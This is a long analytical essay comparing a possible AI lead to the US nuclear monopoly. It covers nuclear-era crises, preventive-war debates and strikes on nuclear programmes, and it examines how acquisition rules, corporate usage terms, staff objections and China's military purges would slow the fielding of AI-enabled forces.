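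In June 1948 Stalin closed the land routes to West Berlin, even though the United States still had a monopoly on atomic weapons and its stockpile was growing. Truman sent B-29 bombers, the type that had destroyed Hiroshima, to Europe. None of those aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, and the Soviets could have worked this out from their shape. The American military thought it too risky to force a convoy through by land, so the allies supplied the city by air.

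Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport aircraft, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have helped keep the crisis limited, but Stalin had other reasons to be cautious. His country was recovering from the Second World War, and he had cut the Red Army from 12 million people in 1945 to just over three million in 1947, according to *Sword and Shield*, a set of university lecture notes.

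### How long the Americans thought they had

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. In 1945, Time's *International Heads Up* quoted scientists who thought other countries would need two to five years. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, believed after talking to industrialists that the United States was three to ten years ahead. Groves expected the monopoly to last far longer.

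| Forecaster | When | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists quoted in the press | 1945 | 1947–50 |
| Interim Committee | June 1945 | 1948–55 |
| General Groves | 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
| *Actual test* | | *August 1949* |

The scientists were right, and the Interim Committee's range was wide enough to include the true date. The CIA did worse, although it had three more years of evidence. In July 1948 it thought the monopoly would most probably last another five years, but the monopoly ended less than 14 months later. The agency repeated its forecast on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. One 1948 war plan was for a war in 1952 in which the Soviet Union still had no bomb.

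In the bargaining model, the leading state is most tempted to attack just before its advantage ends. American leaders could hardly have acted on that logic, because they did not know their advantage was about to end. Their overconfidence may have helped keep the peace by making waiting seem safe. A government that tracks its rival's AI progress month by month would not have that reassurance, although it could still overestimate or underestimate that progress.

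### The years of superiority after 1949

The historian Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) examines American strategy between 1949 and 1954. The Soviet atomic test frightened American officials, and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, made them feel weak. They avoided widening the war while they rearmed. The American nuclear stockpile grew from 299 bombs in 1950 to 841 in 1952, when the Soviet Union probably had about 50. As the balance improved, officials became more willing to threaten escalation. They also knew that their advantage would disappear once the Soviet Union could devastate American cities.

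Trachtenberg shows that senior officials took preventive war more seriously in these years than historians had realised. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would betray the country's principles.

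Eisenhower rejected preventive war, and official policy ruled it out by the end of 1954. He had doubted from early in his presidency that anyone could gain from such a war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, when his planners briefed him on the options in 1953, he said there would not be enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets.

This restraint is more impressive than Truman's because Eisenhower had the bombs. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because interest in attacking rose as an attack became more practical, which is what a rival would fear, and the decision depended heavily on one man's judgement. By 1954 the Soviet Union could also have hit back at America's allies, and probably at some American cities.

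### China in 1964 and Russia in 2006

The United States faced a similar choice over China with far greater superiority. It had 28,133 warheads in 1963 and 29,463 in 1964, according to the NNSA, which maintains them, and China had none. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000–01). President Kennedy was especially worried about a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping it, perhaps by force. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials also considered American air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

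State Department analyst Robert Johnson argued that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power very little, that a strike would only delay them, and that the United States might not find every facility. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone. China tested one the following month. Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear programme and asked how Washington would react, but it did not attack either.

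In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The End of MAD?* that the United States had come close to a first-strike advantage over Russia. Russia's forces had decayed since the Soviet collapse, with 39 per cent fewer long-range bombers, 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines. American missiles had meanwhile become more accurate. Lieber and Press modelled a surprise attack on Russian forces at their normal peacetime alert and found that it could probably destroy every weapon able to reach the United States. The result held when they assumed that American missiles were less accurate and less reliable and that Russian silos were harder.

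Lieber and Press made the same case that year in a shorter *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy", which many Russians took as a statement of American policy. Yegor Gaidar, a former acting prime minister of Russia, wrote that it had an "explosive effect". Peter Flory, a Pentagon official, replied that the United States was not seeking such an advantage. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia, questioned whether any American leader could be confident enough in the model to act on it. Lieber and Press had assumed complete surprise, and Russia could improve its forces' odds of surviving a strike by sending more submarines and mobile missiles on patrol.

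Russia rebuilt its forces with new mobile missiles and submarines rather than attacking before its position got worse, and the United States did not use its advantage to disarm Russia. If the advantage was real, it lasted for some years and then shrank without a war. But it may have existed mainly in a computer model, in which case the episode is better evidence of how a rival reacts to an apparent advantage than to a real one.

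### Showing an edge or hiding it

A state cannot coerce a rival with a weapon the rival does not know about, but revealing the weapon lets the rival start work on a countermeasure. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examined this choice in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), using secret American capabilities from the Cold War. They argue that the decision depends on how easily the rival could respond and on whether the state has other capabilities that would do the same job if the rival countered this one.

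A simple calculation shows how the trade-off works. Let W be the value of a secret weapon in a war, q the chance of war, k the share of that value the rival can remove once it knows, and B the peacetime benefit of showing the weapon. The leader should reveal it if

B > q × k × W

Suppose W is 100, k is 80 per cent and B is 10. If the chance of war is 5 per cent, revealing the weapon loses the leader 4 on average, which is less than B, so it is worthwhile. At a 50 per cent chance of war, the average loss is 40 and the leader should keep the weapon secret. The leader will therefore tend to hide its best weapons in the most dangerous crises, when an accurate picture of the balance might persuade the rival to back down.

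During its monopoly, the United States revealed that it had the bomb but hid almost everything about the stockpile. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law governing atomic energy, complained in 1949 that even Congress did not know whether there were five bombs or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces his speech. Secrecy helped Washington at first because it concealed weakness. But Fuchs had given Moscow production figures it could use to estimate the stockpile, so Stalin may have known more about its size than Congress did.

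In the 1980s the United States developed a secret plan, called Canopy Wing, to disrupt the Soviet command network in a war. An American soldier sold the details to East German intelligence, and the Warsaw Pact began taking countermeasures. The plan had given the United States no bargaining power while it was secret, and it lost much of its military value once the Warsaw Pact knew about it.

Hacking tools are an extreme case. Proving access shows the rival what to repair, so the leader loses nearly all of the advantage by revealing it (k is close to 100 per cent). A rival can see a fleet of drones anyway, and may need years to match it. If the countermeasure takes 12 months and the leader's edge will last only six, the leader loses almost nothing by showing the drones. A short lead in AI would therefore be easiest to use for coercion in areas where new capabilities take longest to build.

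### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Political scientists have tried to measure whether the better-armed side gets its way. Two studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. States with more warheads than their opponent achieved their goals about 54 per cent of the time, and states with fewer did so about 15 per cent of the time. He explains this with a theory of brinkmanship in which both sides would suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but the side with more warheads would suffer somewhat less. That side can therefore run a slightly greater risk, and its opponent tends to back down first.

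Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to change its behaviour. The threats succeeded 20 per cent of the time when the state making them had nuclear weapons and 32 per cent of the time when it did not. They found no sign that a larger arsenal helped. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and that using them would do the attacker too much harm, so a threat to use them is hard to believe unless the attacker's own survival is at stake.

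The two studies count different kinds of cases. Kroenig includes only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and a state can count as winning just by keeping what it has. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only explicit demands for change, most of them made to countries without nuclear weapons. Superiority might help a state resist demands without helping it take anything from others.

Both sets of data have weaknesses. Kroenig counts each contest from both sides, so his 52 observations from 20 crises represent only 26 contests, many of which involve the same few countries. The superpower with more warheads was often also richer and had more allies. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, nuclear states may make harder demands than other states, because weak opponents concede the easy ones before anyone makes a threat. That would lower nuclear states' success rate even if nuclear weapons helped.

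Sechser and Fuhrmann's result is more relevant to a leader in AI, since dictating terms to a rival means forcing change. Kroenig's result would matter more to the rival, which might find it harder to resist small encroachments. Neither study includes a case in which one side could plausibly have escaped retaliation altogether.

Norris (2013) argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, and that the United States could neither keep its superiority nor use it. Each Soviet success then became a reason for another American programme.

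### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have been much more willing to attack a weaker country's unfinished nuclear programme. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which governments attacked such programmes or seriously considered it. They found that a government was more likely to do so if it had recently fought the other country, if that country was highly authoritarian, and if the two had very different foreign policies. The perceived threat explained governments' decisions better than the technical chances of success did.

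Most states that attacked nuclear facilities were trying to stop a country from getting its first nuclear weapon. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear complex in 1991, which was a rare attack of this kind on a country that already had the bomb, and it happened during a war.

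In a later article, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found that such attacks had a mixed record in delaying the bomb. Israel's strike on Osirak may even have been counterproductive. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's effort had been drifting, and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret programme. By contrast, there is no evidence that Syria tried again before its civil war began in 2011.

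The strikes on Iran are the largest attempt so far. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, with the possible exception of a new one at Isfahan. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about that plant on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

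The bombing seems to have stopped work at the damaged sites. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of them since June 2025 (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). Inspectors have not been back, so he relies largely on what outsiders can observe. A satellite picture from January 2026 showed a new roof over a destroyed building at the Natanz site, which could hide either salvage or rebuilding.

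Iran's stock of uranium is the greater worry. As of 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the IAEA cannot establish how much is left or where it is. Three months into the 2026 war, the agency's assessment of the programme had hardly changed, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026).

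The attacks have also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Iran told the UN nuclear agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further strikes, and Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about the programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Perry World House concludes that the campaign has so far neither destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities nor forced it to bargain the programme away.

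The strikes therefore delayed Iran by at least 16 months, during which it apparently did not restore its main plants. This took two wars and led to the loss of reliable knowledge about its uranium. A similar delay would matter much more in a contest over AI, where 16 months is longer than any measured lead. But an attacker could destroy a data centre and still not know who held copies of the model.

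### What carries over to AI

The delay between having a technology and having usable forces is probably the part of the nuclear case that applies best to AI. The United States took about four years to turn a working bomb into a force that could carry out its own war plan, even though it had already used the weapon twice. The government took three years to write a policy on when to use the bomb. A state with a six-month lead in AI might lose that lead before its government agreed on how to use it.

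Espionage is also a risk with AI, and could do more damage than it did with the atomic bomb. Soviet spies stole a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. A thief who copies an AI model has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it.

Stalin could threaten Western Europe but could not destroy American cities, whereas China and Russia now can. This should make an American leader today more cautious than Truman or Eisenhower had to be. It would also make opponents harder to intimidate, and Stalin was already hard to intimidate before he had a bomb.

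Katzke and Futerman think AI would resemble the atomic bomb only if it produced a sudden leap in military power and could also defeat a nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states could keep rough parity with their own projects. By that standard, the bomb was only a partial precedent, because it arrived suddenly in 1945 but took years to become a force that could have decided a war.

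The historical evidence is weakest on whether a rival that is falling behind would attack. The Soviet Union could not have destroyed American bomb factories in 1946, so its restraint is weak evidence of what China would do with cyberweapons and agents inside American companies. In nearly all attacks on nuclear programmes, the attacker was stronger than the target or already at war with it. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to attack to protect its own monopoly than to break someone else's. No nuclear power has clearly attacked a stronger one to stop it from getting further ahead, but nuclear powers have very rarely had both the motive and the means to do so.

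## What would slow an American project

The United States took about four years to turn its first atomic bombs into a force that could carry out its war plan. In 2018 Turchin thought the country was already losing its chance to gain a comparable advantage from AI, and he blamed domestic politics. President Trump was in conflict with other branches of government. Leaks like those of Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, had caused a public outcry. Google employees were campaigning against their company's work on military AI. Turchin suggested that China might take the opportunity instead, because its leaders had more centralised power and a more orderly relationship with private companies.

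All three problems still exist in 2026, though some have changed form. But the longest delays come from how the Pentagon buys new technology and puts it into service, which Turchin left out.

### The best models belong to private companies

Turchin expected the decisive AI to come from an agency like the NSA, which then had about 40,000 employees and a budget of around $10 billion. Instead, private companies built the best models and set conditions on how they can be used. A government that wants one of these models has to accept the company's conditions, get the company to drop them, or use a different model.

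In 2026 the Pentagon tried and failed to make Anthropic drop its conditions on the use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused two days later.

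On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Officials more often give that label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The United States had been at war with Iran for less than a week, and its forces used Claude in that war.

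A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that a federal court in California had ruled differently on a parallel designation. The exclusion stands unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

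The company with the top-ranked public model therefore cannot supply it to the Pentagon. The Pentagon may lose little capability, because OpenAI's and Google's models ranked close behind, but even a small loss could use up much of a short lead. Raschka's three-month gap starts on the date a Claude model first reached the level of China's best model. If another American company's model first reached that level a month later, the Pentagon's own lead would be two months. Officials allowed 180 days for removing Claude, about twice as long as Raschka's gap.

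The dispute may make other companies more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, now that they know what can happen to a company that refuses. It could also make them warier of depending on military customers. The government can also pressure companies in other ways, such as the export controls it used in June to keep foreign nationals away from Anthropic's Mythos, but it is harder to make a company's staff build a model than to stop the company from sharing one.

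### Employees who object

Few people know how to train the most advanced models, and rival companies would gladly hire most of them. This gives them more influence over their employers than most workers in the arms industry have. After employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon lost one supplier, but the programme continued. *Move Fast and Scale*, by Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, and Aaron Sherman, then her speechwriter, lists Maven among the efforts that the Pentagon built on from 2021.

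In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike the Google protesters, they were not objecting to military work. But they wanted a way to slow the automation of AI research, and the case for lasting dominance depends on that automation happening as fast as possible.

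Nobody knows how many of these employees would resign if the government ordered their company to speed up. Signing a letter risks little, and a frightening report about China might change many people's minds. Still, an American project would need some of them, and a few resignations from a critical team could delay it by weeks.

### How the Pentagon buys weapons

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years, and GAO expects it to rise further because several programmes have postponed earlier steps while keeping their delivery dates. The Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest programmes, so a shortage of money does not explain the delays.

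The Pentagon also has a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which programmes should complete within five years. Eighteen of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. GAO looked at eight programmes now on this route and found that seven still had technology that needed more development. A weapon built around a new AI model would probably have the same problem, since the model would be only months old.

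Officials also have poor incentives. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) examines why so much of the money produces so little. Managers fear losing any money they don't commit quickly, so they sign very large development contracts, and their superiors often judge them by how much they spend. The army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-vision headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs. GAO reports that the army will put them in storage and perhaps use some for testing.

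Planning a budget and getting it through Congress normally takes two years, so officials have to request money for a new capability before they know what the latest models can do. If Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which largely limits spending to existing amounts and purposes. Hicks and Sherman calculate that the Pentagon operated under such resolutions for nearly five years in total between 2011 and the launch of their drone initiative in 2023. The 2024 budget was six months late, and in 2025 Congress passed no regular defence budget.

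### What happened to Replicator

That drone initiative, called Replicator, is the best recent test of whether the Pentagon can move faster. Hicks announced in August 2023 that the armed forces would field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be cheap enough to lose in battle and would help offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The initiative cost about $1 billion over two years.

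Normally, one office after another has to approve a new military system, and any of them can stop it. This can take one or two years. For Replicator, the drone program that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched in August 2023, her team put all the offices on the same secure call instead. If eight offices each need three weeks, working at the same time cuts the total from 24 weeks to three. Hicks approved the first drones less than four months after the launch, and troops received some of them in May 2024, about nine months after the launch.

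The Pentagon then struggled to buy the drones in large numbers. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the armed forces had received hundreds of systems, not thousands, by the August 2025 deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) gives the same figure, citing one former official, and The Washington Times (2025) notes that the exact number is classified. But MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had thousands more on contract.

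Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 low-cost systems a month. At that rate, even 999 drones would last about three days. The comparison is a little unfair because many of Ukraine's drones were simpler and cheaper than the ones the Pentagon chose.

Responsible Statecraft cites Wall Street Journal reporting to explain the shortfall. Some of the systems were unreliable, others cost too much or took too long to make, and a few existed only as concepts when the Pentagon selected them. The Pentagon also had trouble buying software that could direct large numbers of different drones in an attack. Better AI might solve the software problem quickly, but it would not create factories. Hicks and Sherman recall that the Chinese company DJI had nearly cornered the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts.

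People in the defence industry call the gap between a working prototype and a large order the "valley of death". Hicks's staff found such gaps between research and development, between a prototype and a funded programme, and between a funded programme and production in useful numbers. Replicator sped up decision-making, but a state that wanted to use a lead in AI would have to get through the later stages just as quickly.

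### Secret networks, data and testing

AI companies mostly run their models in commercial data centres, but the armed forces keep their most sensitive information on separate networks. Before staff can use a model on such a network, someone has to install it, engineers need security clearances, and officials have to grant an "authority to operate". Hicks's staff identified more than 40 barriers to innovation and tried to loosen the rules on these approvals and shorten the wait for clearances.

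Secrecy also complicated Replicator. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, coordinated the initiative but had no authority to classify information. Another office had to write the rules on what officials and companies could reveal. It finished them in the spring of 2024, months after Hicks had chosen the first drones. An AI project would probably involve more secrets, and many of the people who knew them would work for private companies.

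Inaccessible data would also slow the project, because a model cannot plan an army's supply if it cannot read the army's records. In 2021 Hicks ordered the armed forces to make their data accessible and compatible across the department. In 2026 the Pentagon was still ordering the services to hand over up-to-date catalogues of their data.

Then the armed forces have to find out what works. Under Hicks, a Pentagon programme tested 23 new projects in the field and found nine mature enough to pass on to the services. Testing spared the services from taking on the other 14 too early. But if a test takes six months and companies release a better model every three months, the forces will always have a model two generations old. Skipping the tests would save time only if commanders were willing to rely on an untested model.

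### Rivalry between the services

The army, navy and air force each have their own budget, career structure and favourite weapons. Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, wrote that he could not understand why it was so hard to convince air force leaders that drones belonged in their future. The navy spent years developing a drone to spy and strike from aircraft carriers, then turned it into a refuelling tanker. Hicks and Sherman think cultural resistance contributed to that decision, but say it may have been the right one.

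More recently, the army told a battalion in Europe to stop specialising in drone warfare. *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership* (Harper, 2026) reports that the unit had based this work on lessons from Ukraine and would go back to being ordinary airborne infantry. A bipartisan group of lawmakers asked the army to explain the decision (ABC News, *Lawmakers ask Army to explain*, 2026). The army may have had good reasons, but its decision shows how easily a service can undo a change it has begun.

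On 30 September, Hegseth announced his solution, a new Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon wants to name a commander by 7 January and give the services instructions on new careers in robotics. According to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026), each service will also create its own component command. Some of the rivalry may therefore continue inside the new structure.

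In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's drones to a new group under Special Operations Command and its counter-drone work to a separate task force. Another reorganisation might eventually make the programmes more efficient, but it would take staff time away from drones.

The Pentagon also needs Congress to pass a law before it can set up a full combatant command. There is some support for this, as a Senate committee proposed a similar command in June (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). But Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. Williams (2026), in *Defense Business Brief*, links to a report that cancelled projects, investigations and even impeachment could follow under a Democratic Congress. The officials in charge of the plan write that if lawmakers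 do not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

These officials signed their memo on 30 November, and DefenseScoop published its contents two days later. A leaked timetable does far less damage than Snowden's disclosures did, but it suggests that Turchin was right to expect that a large project would be hard to keep secret.

Hegseth's staff call the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army, though Vincent adds that France went on to win the war.

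### Going around the normal process

A president who believed a few months could decide the balance of power might not wait for all this. RAND explored the problem in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants played the president's senior advisers in a crisis, with someone acting as national security adviser, and had to agree on what to recommend. In one exercise, *Infinite Potential*, which RAND ran six times, China was rushing to build AGI and an American company said it had already built it.

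Participants debated what was holding the American companies back. Many proposed more investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies access to classified data. Those who thought whoever got AGI first would benefit most wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Others worried more about the dangers of AI itself and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

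The exercises could not measure how long real agencies would take, because participants only discussed what to do. The people in them who most wanted to act quickly relied on a judgement about AGI that the government had no good way to check. Officials who skipped the usual reviews might save months, or they might spend a great deal of money and frighten China over a false claim.

The Pentagon has bypassed its normal process before. In 2007 Gates made armoured vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs its top purchasing priority. He recalled, in a remark quoted by Hicks and Sherman, that no senior official supported the idea. The department bought tens of thousands of the vehicles, and troops who rode in them suffered about 75 per cent fewer casualties than those in Humvees. But the manufacturers used proven technology, and the programme had an almost unlimited budget. A former manager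 of the programme thought few others could ever have such favourable conditions.

### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

Advocates of a government AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which had to invent much of its technology. The army put General Leslie Groves in charge in September 1942, and his scientists tested a bomb 34 months later. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and employed around 130,000 people at its peak.

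Groves had powers that no Pentagon official has today. He could claim scarce materials ahead of almost every other wartime programme. Because nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work, he built plants for several at once. DuPont built the plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Only a few members of Congress knew what the project's money was for.

Some Manhattan Project employees also had doubts. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until he had made the terms of surrender public and Japan had refused them. The petition never reached him. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could publish their concerns and move to a rival company, neither of which Szilard and his colleagues could do during the war.

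In peacetime, a president would find it hard to obtain the powers Leslie Groves had over the Manhattan Project. A war or serious scare could change that quickly, but it could also alarm the rival the project was meant to overtake.

### How quickly could the United States move?

The United States would start with advantages that Groves lacked. Private companies have already built and paid for the models. The country has about five times as much AI computing power as China and attracts many of the world's best researchers. The Pentagon also wants new models ready for use within 30 days of release. For a cyberattack, it might need little more than a ready model, access to the target and a decision to attack.

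For forces that need new equipment or new organisations, recent experience suggests longer times.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Replicator, from launch to choosing the first drones | 4 months |
| Removing Claude from Pentagon systems | 6 months (deadline) |
| Replicator, from launch to first deliveries | 9 months |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, from announcement to first operations | 12 months (planned) |
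| Replicator, from launch to hundreds of drones | 24 months |
| Manhattan Project, from Groves's appointment to first test | 34 months |
| A weapon on the Pentagon's faster route | 5 years (target) |
| An average major weapon | More than 12 years |

The gaps between American and Chinese models in 2026 ranged from about three to eight months. The Pentagon took more than three months to choose the first Replicator drones and more than eight to receive any. Unless it already had drones, data and trained crews, an American lead in models would probably end before the armed forces could make much use of it outside cyberwarfare.

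How much that would matter depends on how quickly China could field forces of its own.

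## What would slow a Chinese or a Russian project

Xi Jinping can order a Chinese company to work for the armed forces, and neither he nor Vladimir Putin has to wait for an independent legislature to pass a budget. Turchin expected this central control to give China an advantage. But Xi has also used his control to remove most of his senior generals, and it is not clear that he wants to build AGI.

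### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not, and might never be, the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House of Representatives committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry as electricity is, and are not aiming for AGI. The two countries also differ in their spending. The four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending this year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

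The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, disagrees, arguing that Beijing pursues frontier breakthroughs and adoption across the economy as two parts of one strategy. Its evidence includes a Politburo session Xi held in 2018, local AGI programmes dating from 2020, and the central government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which the foundation says contains targets linked to AGI. This evidence shows what officials promise, and local officials have good reason to repeat whatever phrase their superiors favour. How Beijing uses its scarce chips would be better evidence.

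China has about a fifth as much AI computing power as the United States. If an American project used a tenth of the American total, China would have to use half of its own to match it. Xi could order that, but it would take chips away from the factories and services that are supposed to be adopting AI. Even if Jamestown is right that Beijing wants both, the two aims compete for the same chips.

China's emphasis on adoption could still help it field forces quickly. A country whose factories and ports already use AI has more trained people and better data when its armed forces want the same tools. China might therefore get a new model later than the United States but need less time to put it to use.

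### Xi's purge of the generals

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Xi has removed five of the six generals who joined or stayed on the commission in 2022. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, lost his post in 2023. The party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman, and Miao Hua, who ran political work, in 2025. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

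In October the Communist Party confirmed the expulsion of a record 33 senior figures, including Zhang Youxia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026). *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026), on the Taiwanese news portal 蕃新聞, reports that 16 of them came from the armed forces. The only general left on the Central Military Commission is Zhang Shengmin, whose career has been in discipline and personnel work. He joined the Politburo at the same meeting, but the party added no one else to the commission, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

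Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, tried to measure the whole campaign for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They found that the party had officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals since 2022 and that another 65 were missing or possibly purged. The second number is less certain because it is based on officers missing meetings they should have attended. In February, confirmed appointees held only 11 of 52 key posts. Acting officers held 23, another 12 appeared vacant, and the researchers had no information about the remaining six.

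By August newly promoted generals had taken over some important commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explains in CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* that rebuilding will take time because officers typically serve three to five years at one grade before promotion, and the purges have removed more than a third of those next in line for the top commands.

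The clearest effects of the purges so far are on large exercises. In 2024 the PLA began exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of events that angered Beijing. In April 2025, after purges in the command responsible for Taiwan, it took 19 days to begin a smaller drill and did not announce its name until the second day. China also held only six exercises with Russia in 2025, down from 14 the year before, and none combined several services. Politics may explain some of this. Routine operations continued much as before, and a large exercise in December 2025 went well a week after Xi appointed a new regional commander.

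The units that matter most for AI have suffered less. The October expulsions included Zhao Xiaozhe, a former deputy head of the commission's science and technology body, but as of February the leaders of the Cyberspace Force had kept their jobs, as had the commanders of the Aerospace Force and the Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's networks. A hacking campaign that used a new Chinese model might therefore face little delay, while a plan that required the navy, the Rocket Force and several regional commands to work together could face a long one.

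Such delays could decide which country fields its forces first. In the earlier example, a follower that fielded its forces in 24 months finished six months ahead of a leader that needed 36. If China were that follower and the purges added a year to its fielding time, the United States would instead hold the advantage for six months.

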